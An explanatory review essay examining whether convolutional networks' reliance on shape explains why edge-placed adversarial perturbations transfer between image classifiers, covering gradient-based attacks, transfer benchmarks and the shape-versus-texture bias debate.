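# Does shape bias in convolutional networks explain why adversarial perturbations on edges and contours transfer?

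## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a neural network misclassify it, even though the network labelled the original correctly. Each pixel changes slightly in brightness or colour, usually by too little for a person to notice. Some perturbations also work on networks other than the one the attacker used to compute them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that one altered image often fools several networks with different designs and training data.

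An adversarial perturbation transfers when an attacker computes it on one network, the surrogate, and it misleads another, the target. The attacker has full access to the surrogate's weights, while the target only receives the finished image. Transfer matters for security because an attacker who cannot look inside a deployed system can compute the perturbation on a public network instead. It is also a puzzle, because two networks that share no weights must have something else in common if the same faint pattern misleads both.

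Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attribute transfer to similar decision boundaries. Around any given image, different networks separate the classes in similar places. This leaves open why the boundaries are similar. One proposed answer is that convolutional networks all recognise objects by shape, which edges and contours carry. These networks are image classifiers that slide small filters across a picture layer by layer. If they do all rely on shape, a perturbation that disturbs edges and contours would damage evidence that every such network uses, and it should transfer best.

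### How an attacker computes a perturbation

Training a network means computing a loss L, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label, and adjusting the weights to lower it. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in a single step:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

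Here x is the original image, x' is the attacked one, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives how fast the loss would rise if each colour value rose. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient value, +1 or −1, so every colour value moves by ε, the perturbation budget. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, ε = 16 lets each value move by at most 16 levels, and many papers write the same budget as 16/255. Other papers limit the total size of the perturbation through its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

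An invented example with four grey pixels, with values 120, 100, 110 and 90, shows both the attack and its transfer. Three linear classifiers each multiply every pixel by a weight, add up the results, and output "zebra" if the sum is above zero. The attacker uses the first classifier as the surrogate. Its loss rises as its sum falls, so an attack with ε = 16 lowers every pixel with a positive weight and raises every pixel with a negative one. The pixels become 104, 116, 94 and 106.

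| Classifier | Weights on the four pixels | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.4 | 16.0 | −6.4 |
| Target A | 0.6, −0.2, −0.1, −0.3 | 14.0 | −2.0 |
| Target B | 0.3, 0.2, −0.15, −0.3 | 12.5 | 8.5 |

The surrogate's score drops by 16 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 22.4, and its answer changes. Target A's weights match the surrogate's in sign on three of the four pixels. Its score drops by 16, and it also gets the answer wrong. Target B's weights match in sign on only two pixels, so the effects mostly cancel and it still outputs "zebra". For linear classifiers, transfer depends only on how far the target's weights agree in sign with the surrogate's, how large the target's weights are, and how much margin the target had to begin with.

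Real images have far more than four values, so the change to each can be very small. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated that if an attack changes each of n inputs by ε, and the average weight has size m, the score moves by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average weight has size 0.001, shifting each value by one level moves the score by about 150.

Deep networks are only roughly linear, and their gradient changes as the image changes. An iterated version of the attack, I-FGSM, therefore takes T small steps of size ε/T and recomputes the gradient after each. This fools the surrogate nearly every time. It transfers worse than the single step, though, and Dong and colleagues argued that it overfits: the greedy steps end in a poor local maximum of the surrogate's loss, one that other networks are unlikely to share. Their momentum version, MI-FGSM, carries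 an accumulated gradient g from step to step:

g(t+1) = μ · g(t) + ∇L(x(t)) / ‖∇L(x(t))‖₁

x(t+1) = x(t) + (ε/T) · sign(g(t+1))

The accumulated gradient starts at zero. At each step, the attack divides the new gradient by the sum of its absolute values, because gradients differ in scale from one step to the next. It then scales the old total by the decay factor μ, adds the normalized gradient, and moves every pixel in the direction of the new total. This builds up directions that persist over several steps and cancels those that flip back and forth. When μ = 0, the method is the same as I-FGSM.

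### How far ordinary attacks transfer

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measures how well more than a hundred published attacks transfer under one set of conditions. Most of the attacks used ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, as the surrogate. The test images were 1,000 pictures compatible with ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which most such classifiers train. The perturbation budget was ε = 16, and the iterated attacks took ten steps of 1.6 levels. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that each network misclassified, for the three attacks above and for OPS, the strongest in the comparison, which gathers gradients through many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the input.

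| Network attacked | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate itself) | 49.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 57.9 | 98.8 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2 | 33.6 | 53.4 | 98.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 | 37.4 | 98.7 |
| ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 | 14.5 | 90.6 |
| PiT | 14.1 | 11.7 | 22.5 | 95.3 |
| Visformer | 18.7 | 14.4 | 26.2 | 97.1 |
| Swin | 19.4 | 15.7 | 28.1 | 96.3 |

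VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 are convolutional. The last four are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate them to one another. MI-FGSM averages about 50% on the three convolutional targets and about 23% on the transformers. Ordinary transfer is substantial but far from complete, and it is weaker when the target's design differs more from the surrogate's.

As the OPS column shows, OPS raises the rate on Swin from 28.1% to 96.3% with the same surrogate and budget, and nothing in its method involves edges or contours. A new edge-based attack could therefore beat MI-FGSM by a wide margin because of something else in its design. Weak baselines are also common in this literature. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that several recent attacks do worse than older ones that their developers had apparently not compared them with.

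These rates probably overstate transfer somewhat, because the benchmark counts every wrong label, including mistakes the target would have made without an attack. One target is an adversarially trained network, meaning it was trained on adversarial examples to make small perturbations less likely to fool it. Its error rate is 40.0% under FGSM, 39.7% under I-FGSM and 40.6% under MI-FGSM. Since the rate barely changes with the attack, it is most likely the network's ordinary error rate.

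*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem by using 500 images that all the compared networks already classified correctly. Its plain attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes as I-FGSM with a random starting point and clipping to the budget. From a ResNet-50 surrogate at ε = 16, PGD fooled ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, on 8.8% of images, and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B on 3.0% and 6.8%. Lowering ε to 4 reduced PGD's average across the three networks from 6.2% to 2.8%, and the average for OPS from 71.9% to 14.3%. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, PGD did not transfer at all, even at ε = 16.

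The same experiments cast doubt on the perturbation budget of 16 that most of the field uses. A perturbation that large may simply spoil the picture, so that many networks misclassify it without sharing any specific weakness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues support this with results from a different surrogate. At ε = 16, PGD on an adversarially trained Swin-B has an average success rate of 78.5% against ordinary networks. That figure could also mean that PGD on adversarially trained surrogates finds directions to which many networks are sensitive. But at ε = 4, PGD on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fools an ordinary ResNet-50 on only 5.6% of images, which fits the first explanation better, although the surrogate is different. Edge attacks need the same scrutiny, since a strong enough perturbation along an object's outline visibly damages the object.

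### Edges, contours and textures

An edge is any sharp local change in brightness or colour, whether or not it bounds an object. A contour is an edge that bounds an object or one of its parts. Texture is the repeated surface pattern of a region, such as fur or brick.

A photograph of a zebra shows why the difference between edges and contours matters. The line where the zebra's back meets the sky is a contour. The borders of its stripes are often stronger edges than that line, but they belong to the animal's texture and don't outline any part of its body. If an attacker runs an edge detector over the photograph and perturbs only the pixels it marks, most of the perturbation may land on stripes. A network that recognised zebras by their stripes alone would be highly vulnerable to this perturbation, even though it ignored the animal's outline. For a plain white mug on a dark table, by contrast,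 edges and contours nearly coincide.

Shape can be local or global. Local shape is the arrangement of edges within a small patch, such as the curve of a hoof or the point of an ear. Global shape is the layout of the whole outline, with the legs under the body and the head at one end. Cutting the photograph into tiles and shuffling them would destroy the global shape but preserve most of the local shape.

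Papers do not use "edge" and "contour" uniformly. Cosgrove and Yuille (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, point out that edges may not correspond to object boundaries and treat boundary detection as a separate task. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) uses "contour" for the entire area inside an object's outline. It splits 200 perturbations into that area and the background and compares what each part contributes to the attack. This comparison bears on whether perturbing the object matters more than perturbing its surroundings, but not on whether the object's outline matters more than the texture inside it.

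### The three links

Spelled out, the shape explanation is a chain:

1. Convolutional networks rely on object shape to classify images.
2. Edges carry shape, so perturbing edges damages evidence that all these networks use.
3. Edge perturbations therefore transfer better than other perturbations of the same size.

The least controversial part of the claim is that edges carry shape. *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness Under Diverse Adversarial* (2021) calls edge features "an effective way for modelling shape" and trains classifiers on edge maps alone. Cosgrove and Yuille offer the intuition that a network whose later processing builds on edges will fail if an attacker obscures them. However, edges also carry texture, such as a zebra's stripes, which limits how far this supports the claim.

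It is less clear that a small perturbation can damage edges. *Shape Defense*, which proposes using edge maps to protect classifiers, starts from the observation that edges stay the same under moderate, imperceptible perturbations. A person looking at an attacked image of a zebra still sees the outline in the same place, and a simple edge detector will often find it there too. So if a faint perturbation harms the evidence about shape, it must do so inside the network, by disturbing how filters respond to an edge that is still in the image. A shared reliance on shape is not enough to explain transfer, because the perturbation must also disturb other networks' responses to edges in a similar way.

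Attack papers have claimed something close to the chain's conclusion for years. *FineFool* (2018) reports strong correlations between perturbations and object contours, and builds an attack that concentrates on contours. Such a correlation shows where perturbations fall, but not whether their position makes them transfer. *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (2023) makes the transfer claim outright for object detectors, which locate objects in a scene as well as naming them. Its attack changed around 15% of the pixels in the object's area, on 1,000 images. Across 15 detectors that were not used to compute the perturbation, the contour pattern left fewer objects detected than the other fixed patterns did. This is direct evidence of an advantage, but detectors may well depend on contours more than classifiers do, because they have to find an object's extent to draw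 a box around it.

### What the explanation predicts

If the chain holds, edge-placed perturbations should transfer better than perturbations placed elsewhere at equal budget. The meaning of "equal" needs care, as the four-pixel example shows. Suppose that the first and fourth pixels lie on an edge. All three classifiers have weights of the same sign on those two, and the disagreements fall on the other pixels. An attacker who moves only the edge pixels, by 22.6 levels each, spends the same L2 norm as the original attack did on all four. The scores fall to −4.4 for the surrogate, −6.4 for target A and −1.1 for target B, so the perturbation now fools target B as well. If the limit is 16 levels per pixel instead, the same two pixels bring the scores only to 1.6, −0.4 and 2.9, and the attack fails on the surrogate itself. (The example assumes what is in dispute, namely that the networks agree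 mainly on edges.)

Under a per-pixel limit ε, a perturbation confined to edges starts at a disadvantage against one that covers the whole image. The fair comparison is with a perturbation that changes the same number of pixels away from edges, with the same ε and the same method of computation. Studies that drop the limit cannot settle whether targeting edges improves transfer, because any gain might come from larger changes. *Structure Matters*, by Peng, Zheng and colleagues, uses perturbations that follow the structure of the image to seek transfer, but it deliberately relaxes the small-perturbation constraint to allow perceptible changes.

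The explanation also predicts that edge-placed perturbations will fool targets with more shape bias more often. Researchers measure shape bias with images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a teapot's outline filled with zebra stripes. Among the answers that match either the shape or the texture, shape bias is the share that match the shape. A test of the prediction has to compare edge-placed perturbations with other perturbations on the same targets, because a network that is fragile in general will fail more often under any attack.

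Finally, if training lowers a network's shape bias, the advantage of placing perturbations on edges should shrink for that network. This prediction is less likely to come true by accident than a difference between existing networks, which also differ in size, design, training data and accuracy. Retraining one design to rely less on shape keeps most of these factors constant, though it may change other things besides shape bias.

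The predictions about shape bias matter most, because perturbations placed on edges could transfer better even if networks ignored objects' outlines and recognised everything by the edges inside textures. If shape explains this advantage, it should be larger on contours than on texture edges such as stripes and brickwork, and it should rise and fall with shape bias. If the explanation is global shape in particular, disturbing the layout of the outline should also have a larger effect than disturbing the same amount of edge in scattered fragments.

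Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet reportedly favour texture over shape, which seems to contradict the first step of the shape explanation. *Shape Defense* suggests that this preference may be the main reason they are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which is nearly the opposite claim. The contradiction may be only partial, because a network that follows texture when the two cues conflict can still use shape when they agree, as they do in ordinary photographs. The explanation requires only that networks use shape enough, and in similar enough ways, for the same perturbation to mislead them.

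## Do convolutional networks prefer shape or texture?

The shape explanation requires that convolutional networks recognise objects by their shape. The best-known evidence against this comes from images that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, which most networks classify by texture. More recent experiments weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy a network loses, and their results conflict on which cue matters more.

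One kind of experiment measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, and the other measures how much the network depends on each cue in ordinary photographs.

### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with elephant skin. They took the shapes from 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car, bottle and knife. They took the textures from 48 other pictures, three per category. For animals, these were close-ups of skin or fur. Many man-made objects have no distinctive surface, so their texture pictures showed many copies of the object, such as bottles side by side. The researchers replaced any source picture that at least one of the four networks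 in the study misclassified.

Style transfer then merged the pictures in pairs. This technique alters one image until its local patterns, as a trained network encodes them, match those of a second image, while roughly preserving the first image's layout. There are five merged images for each pairing of the 16 shape categories with the 16 texture categories, or 1,280 in total. The analysis excludes the 80 images whose shape and texture belong to the same category, because they contain no conflict.

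The networks choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and Geirhos and colleagues mapped these to the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counts as "cat". Ten people saw the same images for a fraction of a second each and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. Written as a formula, the score is

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of shape answers and n_t the number of texture answers.

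Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that a ResNet-50 gave the shape answer on 11.7% of these images and the texture answer on 48.4%. On 1,200 images that makes about 140 shape answers and 581 texture answers, so its shape bias is 140 / 721, or about 19%. The network gave neither answer on the other 479 or so images, which don't affect the score.

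The figures that Geirhos and colleagues obtained are:

| Observer | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

People followed shape almost without exception. A separate group that Geirhos and colleagues told to ignore the shape and click on the texture still showed a substantial shape bias. The networks favored texture, though to very different degrees, and AlexNet came fairly close to an even split. The values also depend on how a network was trained. Hermann and colleagues trained their own AlexNet and VGG-16 and measured shape biases of 28.2% and 11.2%, so a difference of ten points between two published figures may mean little.

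### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

To find out whether convolutional networks can learn to prefer shape, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet. They used style transfer to repaint every ImageNet photograph once, in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. Texture then no longer predicts the class, but the outline mostly survives. They chose a different style-transfer method from the one used for the test images, so that a network could not score well just by getting used to one method's quirks.

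A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs has the correct class among its top five guesses for 92.9% of ordinary photographs but only 16.4% of the repainted ones in Stylized-ImageNet. When the network is trained on Stylized-ImageNet instead, it reaches 79.0% on repainted pictures and 82.6% on ordinary photographs, and its shape bias is 81% rather than 22%. The architecture is the same in both cases, so the texture preference comes from the training data, not from convolution itself.

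Training on stylized images alone lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. The network's first guess is right for 60.2% of them, compared with 76.1% for the standard ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also trained a network on stylized images and ImageNet together, which raised accuracy to 74.6%. They then trained that network further on ImageNet alone to produce what they call Shape-ResNet, which reached 76.7%.

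Geirhos and colleagues give no figure for the shape bias of Shape-ResNet, despite its name, or of the jointly trained network. Hermann and colleagues include the jointly trained network in a chart of shape bias against accuracy, but don't state its value. Half of the jointly trained network's training pictures have their natural texture, which still helps to predict the class, and its near-normal accuracy on ImageNet suggests that it uses this texture. It may well still lean towards texture, so using it as an example of a shape-biased network would require measuring its shape bias first.

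Claims about robustness need the same caution. On a standard set of corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, the jointly trained network has a mean error score of 69.3, against 76.7 for the ordinary network (lower is better). The network trained only on stylized images has a shape bias of 81% but scores 77.3, no better than the ordinary network. More shape bias alone therefore probably doesn't explain the joint network's robustness, since training on two versions of every picture is also a large change.

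### What produces the texture preference

Hermann and colleagues looked for the cause in the training process. They first checked whether shape is harder for these networks to learn, by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on conflict images with either the shape or the texture as the correct label. One image set contained large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H built from Ts. In these images, the shape and the texture are both letters and differ only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

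Data augmentation, which means randomly altering training images so that the network sees more variety, turned out to matter most. The standard recipe crops a random rectangle from each photograph, covering as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. The crop often contains part of an animal's coat and little of its outline, so texture is the more dependable cue. When Hermann and colleagues took crops from the centre of the image instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4% and that of VGG-16 from 11.2% to 15.8%.

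Distorting colours, blurring images and adding noise during training also raised shape bias, and the effects added up. Each row of the table adds one change to the ResNet-50 training in the row above.

| Training | Shape bias (%) | Shape answers (% of images) | Texture answers (% of images) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 |
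| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 |
| + more frequent augmentation | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 |
| + three times the training length | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 |

Hermann and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 with a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector, applied to half of its images. Its shape bias rose only to 24.8%, and its rate of shape answers went from 11.7% to 12.8%. Training on edge-filtered images evidently does little to make a network follow shape. This is perhaps not surprising, since edges carry texture too.

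The training objective had a smaller effect. A ResNet-50 that learned to predict how far an image had been rotated, and then learned the ImageNet classes on top, had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained the ordinary way. A network trained with SimCLR, which rewards similar outputs for altered versions of the same image, reached 37.0%. But a network trained on ordinary labels with SimCLR's augmentations reached 40.4%, so most of SimCLR's gain seems to come from the augmentations.

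Changing the architecture made little difference in most comparisons. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with local attention, the operation transformers rely on, gave 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the original. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%.

Hermann and colleagues also tested whether texture-preferring networks discard shape altogether. They froze trained networks and fitted linear classifiers to the activity of their inner layers to predict either the shape or the texture category of a conflict image. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. From the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, they recovered shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. In ResNet-50, texture was easier to recover (80.9%) than shape (66.2%). Shape became harder to recover in the layers that followed.

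Networks that classify images mostly by texture still encode a good deal of information about shape, and lose some of it only near the output. Shape could therefore still explain why the perturbations transfer, because a perturbation could disturb shape information in the inner layers of several networks at once. But it would change their classifications only to the extent that the output depends on that information.

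### Networks that receive only small patches

A network can recognise ImageNet's classes fairly well without access to global shape. Brendel and Bethge (2019) showed this in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* with BagNet, a modified ResNet-50 that collects evidence for each class from small square patches, regardless of where they lie in the picture. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the area of a standard image, the correct class was among its top five predictions 87.6% of the time. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, it did about as well as AlexNet.

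Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets on both ordinary and stylized pictures, training a separate network for each. The table gives top-five accuracy in percent.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (no patch limit) | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet, 33 × 33 patches | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet, 17 × 17 patches | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet, 9 × 9 patches | 70.0 | 10.0 |

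Patches of 9 by 9 pixels hold little more than a scrap of fur or a corner, yet they are enough for 70% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Once the repainting has removed the natural textures, local evidence is no longer enough, and a network has to combine evidence over longer distances.

This shows that a network could do well on ImageNet without global shape, but not that ordinary networks do without it. Brendel and Bethge offer some evidence for the second claim. BagNets resemble VGG-16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 in which features they are sensitive to, which mistakes they make and how parts of the image interact. The result also doesn't rule out the use of local shape. A patch 33 pixels wide can contain an eye, a beak or the rim of a cup, so a BagNet may rely on short arrangements of edges as much as on texture.

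### Objections to the cue-conflict score

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that a forced choice between two cues cannot measure how much a network relies on either. A network may classify a merged image by its texture because the texture is more prominent there, even if it relies more on shape in normal photographs. The forced choice also leaves out colour.

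They have three objections to the images and the procedure. First, the texture half of a merged image also includes other cues. A texture made from chairs contains pieces of chair outline and chair colour, and a network that classifies the image as a chair may be responding to those. Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. Convolutional networks add up evidence from the whole picture, so texture counts for more than shape because it covers more area. Third, participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which could have nudged them towards shape.

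One control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives the second objection some support. They cut texture pictures to the outline of an object from another category and left the background white. The networks preferred texture less strongly on these images, as the objection predicts. However, Geirhos and colleagues warn that the images are harder to interpret because they separate shape from texture less clearly.

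Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the formula for shape bias. A network that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that names them on 80% and 20%, although the second is far better at recognising both cues. Shape bias can also rise just because a network has become worse at texture. For example, the rotation-trained ResNet-50 of Hermann and colleagues has a shape bias ten points higher than its ordinary counterpart. Its rate of shape answers is almost the same (14.2% against 13.5%), but its rate of texture answers is much lower (29.8% against 48.2%).

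The size of texture's lead over shape also depends heavily on which labels the networks can choose from. Kim and colleagues tested many convolutional networks trained on ImageNet on the cue-conflict images. When the networks could choose among all the labels, their average accuracy was 4% for shape and 21% for texture. When the choice was restricted to a few preselected categories, the averages were 20% and 30%. These accuracies would correspond to a shape bias of 16% with all the labels and 40% with the restricted set.

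They also compared how well networks recognise each category's shape in the merged images with how well the same networks recognise plain silhouettes and edge drawings. The results for merged images correlated with those for edge drawings but hardly with those for silhouettes. If this is right, the shape-bias score mostly measures the use of local shape, and a high score would be weak evidence that a network uses the layout of the whole outline.

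None of this reverses the original finding. Kim and colleagues still found that convolutional networks recognised textures more often than shapes, 63% against 46%, on a new set of cleaner pictures with 10 categories chosen for their shape and 10 for their texture. The categories differ, so the two figures are only loosely comparable. Most ImageNet-trained networks probably do prefer texture when it conflicts with shape, but the size of that preference is uncertain.

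### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues propose measuring a network's dependence on a cue directly, by weakening that cue in an otherwise ordinary photograph and seeing how much accuracy is left. They applied four alterations to 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs with high confidence.

To suppress global shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. To suppress local shape, they used a 6 by 6 grid instead. To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but is designed to preserve strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale. Twenty people also took part, this time clicking on written category names instead of icons. A network's answer counted as correct only if the network assigned the right category a probability above 0.5.

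The table gives the accuracy on altered images as a percentage of the accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
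| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvMixer | 92.0 | 43.7 | 81.5 | 89.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ViT and CLIP ViT are transformers, and the other networks are convolutional. CLIP was trained on pairs of images and captions. For every network, the 6 by 6 shuffle hurts performance by far the most. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this reliance considerably. The two ResNet-50 rows support the claim about training, since both use the same architecture.

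The pattern holds for most categories. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, weakening local shape left 24% of the original accuracy on average, while weakening texture left 62%. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes. The exceptions include zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall, which a repeating pattern identifies. When Burgert and colleagues weakened two cues at once, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour. Results were similar when the network's most likely category counted as its answer, without the 0.5 threshold.

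"Local shape" here means parts of objects, such as a head or a wheel, which are somewhat larger than a short stretch of edge and much smaller than an outline. On an image 224 pixels wide, the tiles are about 75 pixels wide in a 3 by 3 grid and about 37 in a 6 by 6 grid. Edges well inside a tile survive either shuffle. The basic ResNet-50 loses only 17% of its accuracy when the larger tiles are shuffled and 72% when the smaller ones are. Much of the evidence it needs must therefore lie in structures that fit into 75 pixels but are often cut apart by 37-pixel tiles.

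This is compatible with the BagNet results. A random 33 by 33 pixel patch of the shuffled image has only about a one in fifty chance of lying entirely within a 37-pixel tile, so the shuffle would also disrupt most of the patches a BagNet uses. A large drop in accuracy under the 6 by 6 shuffle therefore doesn't prove that a network uses information a BagNet cannot.

Shuffling also creates false edges where tiles meet. Burgert and colleagues tested their effect by copying only the seams, two pixels wide, from a shuffled image onto the intact original. With an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54.0% with the seams alone and 6.9% with the full shuffle. The seams thus account for roughly half of the damage, though not all of this is an artefact, because they interrupt real edges too. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, scored 91.1% with the seams and 34.7% with the shuffle. The older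 network seems quite sensitive to edges unrelated to the object. This is somewhat relevant to edge attacks, although the seams can be far stronger than any small perturbation.

A more serious problem is that the alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue the alterations left. By their measure, the 6 by 6 shuffle leaves 17.6% of the shape information and all of the texture. The bilateral filter, at nearly the setting used in the main experiment, leaves 52.1% of the texture and 79.6% of the shape. Networks might lose more accuracy in the shape test simply because the shuffle removes more of the shape than the filter removes of the texture.

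### Matching the damage

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that measurements of how much shape remains in an altered image can mislead. Shifting a whole picture five pixels to the side leaves the object's shape intact, but it sharply lowers the shape scores that Burgert and colleagues used because the edges no longer line up with the original.

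Their remedy is to compare alterations that do the same harm to the differences between categories. They describe each image by a long list of numbers that record how much fine and coarse detail each region contains. From the unaltered images they work out the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories. Then they calculate

J = S_B / S_W

S_B measures how far the category averages lie from the overall average, and S_W how far the images scatter around the average of their own category. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A high J means compact, well-separated categories. The damage done by an alteration, which they call the Semantic Degradation Index, is

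SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

If blurring lowered J from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the index would be 0.25. Another distortion with the same index counts as equally harmful.

To suppress texture, Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur at many strengths. To disrupt shape, they replaced tile shuffling with grid distortion, which stretches and squeezes the image without creating seams. At equal values of the index, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks depend more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues found.

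The criticism of unequal strength is convincing, but the new result does not settle the question. Jiang and colleagues changed the shape alteration as well as the method of comparison. Stretching an image bends its contours but leaves an ear joined to a head and a wheel a closed curve, so it may preserve much of the local shape that the 6 by 6 shuffle breaks up. A network that relied heavily on local shape could therefore still perform fairly well on stretched images. Their index also measures what a fixed set of hand-designed features loses, which may differ from what a trained network loses.

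Gaussian blur softens every edge, whether on the outline or in the fur. Burgert and colleagues found that it preserved 66.2% of the shape information, compared with 79.6% for the bilateral filter. Part of what Jiang and colleagues count as dependence on texture may be dependence on sharp edges. Both studies find that accuracy falls when fine-grained edge structure is degraded, and they disagree mainly about whether to call that structure shape or texture. The label matters less than the dependence on edges for the question of whether edge perturbations exploit something that networks share.

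### Texture in ordinary photographs

In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) tried to measure the influence of texture without altering photographs. They ran 362,880 pictures of 56 kinds of texture, such as "striped" or "honeycombed", through ResNet-50 and several other networks, and recorded which object each network predicted. A texture has a high association score with an object if networks label most pictures of that texture as that object and do so for few other textures. Over 25,000 of the pictures received an object label with confidence at or near 100%, even though they showed no object.

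Hoak and colleagues then assigned a texture to every photograph in ImageNet's validation set by comparing the network's output for the photograph with each texture's association scores and choosing the closest match. They called the most common texture in each object class its dominant texture. Networks were far more accurate on photographs with their class's dominant texture than on the rest, with a gap of up to 66%. In ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify with high confidence, over 90% of the images did not have the dominant texture of their true class.

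These numbers are weaker evidence for dependence on texture than they appear, because the method is partly circular. If a network labels a photograph of a bird "honeycomb", its output resembles its output for honeycomb pictures, so the procedure assigns the photograph a honeycomb-like texture whether or not it has one. The procedure then counts the mistake as one made on a photograph with a non-dominant texture. Mistakes would therefore be concentrated among the non-dominant textures even if texture had played no part in causing them.

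Hoak and colleagues checked their labels against human judgement. Ten students chose the best of four textures for 200 photographs each, and agreed with the procedure 61% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The labels therefore contain real information about texture, but because the students disagreed with about two in five of them, the gap of 66% is probably a considerable overestimate. The firmest finding is the first, that texture alone can produce a confident answer. It does not show what the network needs in a photograph that has both shape and texture.

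### Which kind of shape the explanation can use

If "shape" means the layout of an object's whole outline, the explanation's first claim, that networks rely on shape, is weak for ordinary ImageNet-trained networks. BagNets do well without using this layout, and a basic ResNet-50 keeps most of its accuracy when a 3 by 3 shuffle destroys the layout. For these networks, disturbing the outline as a whole should therefore add little to the effect of disturbing its pieces.

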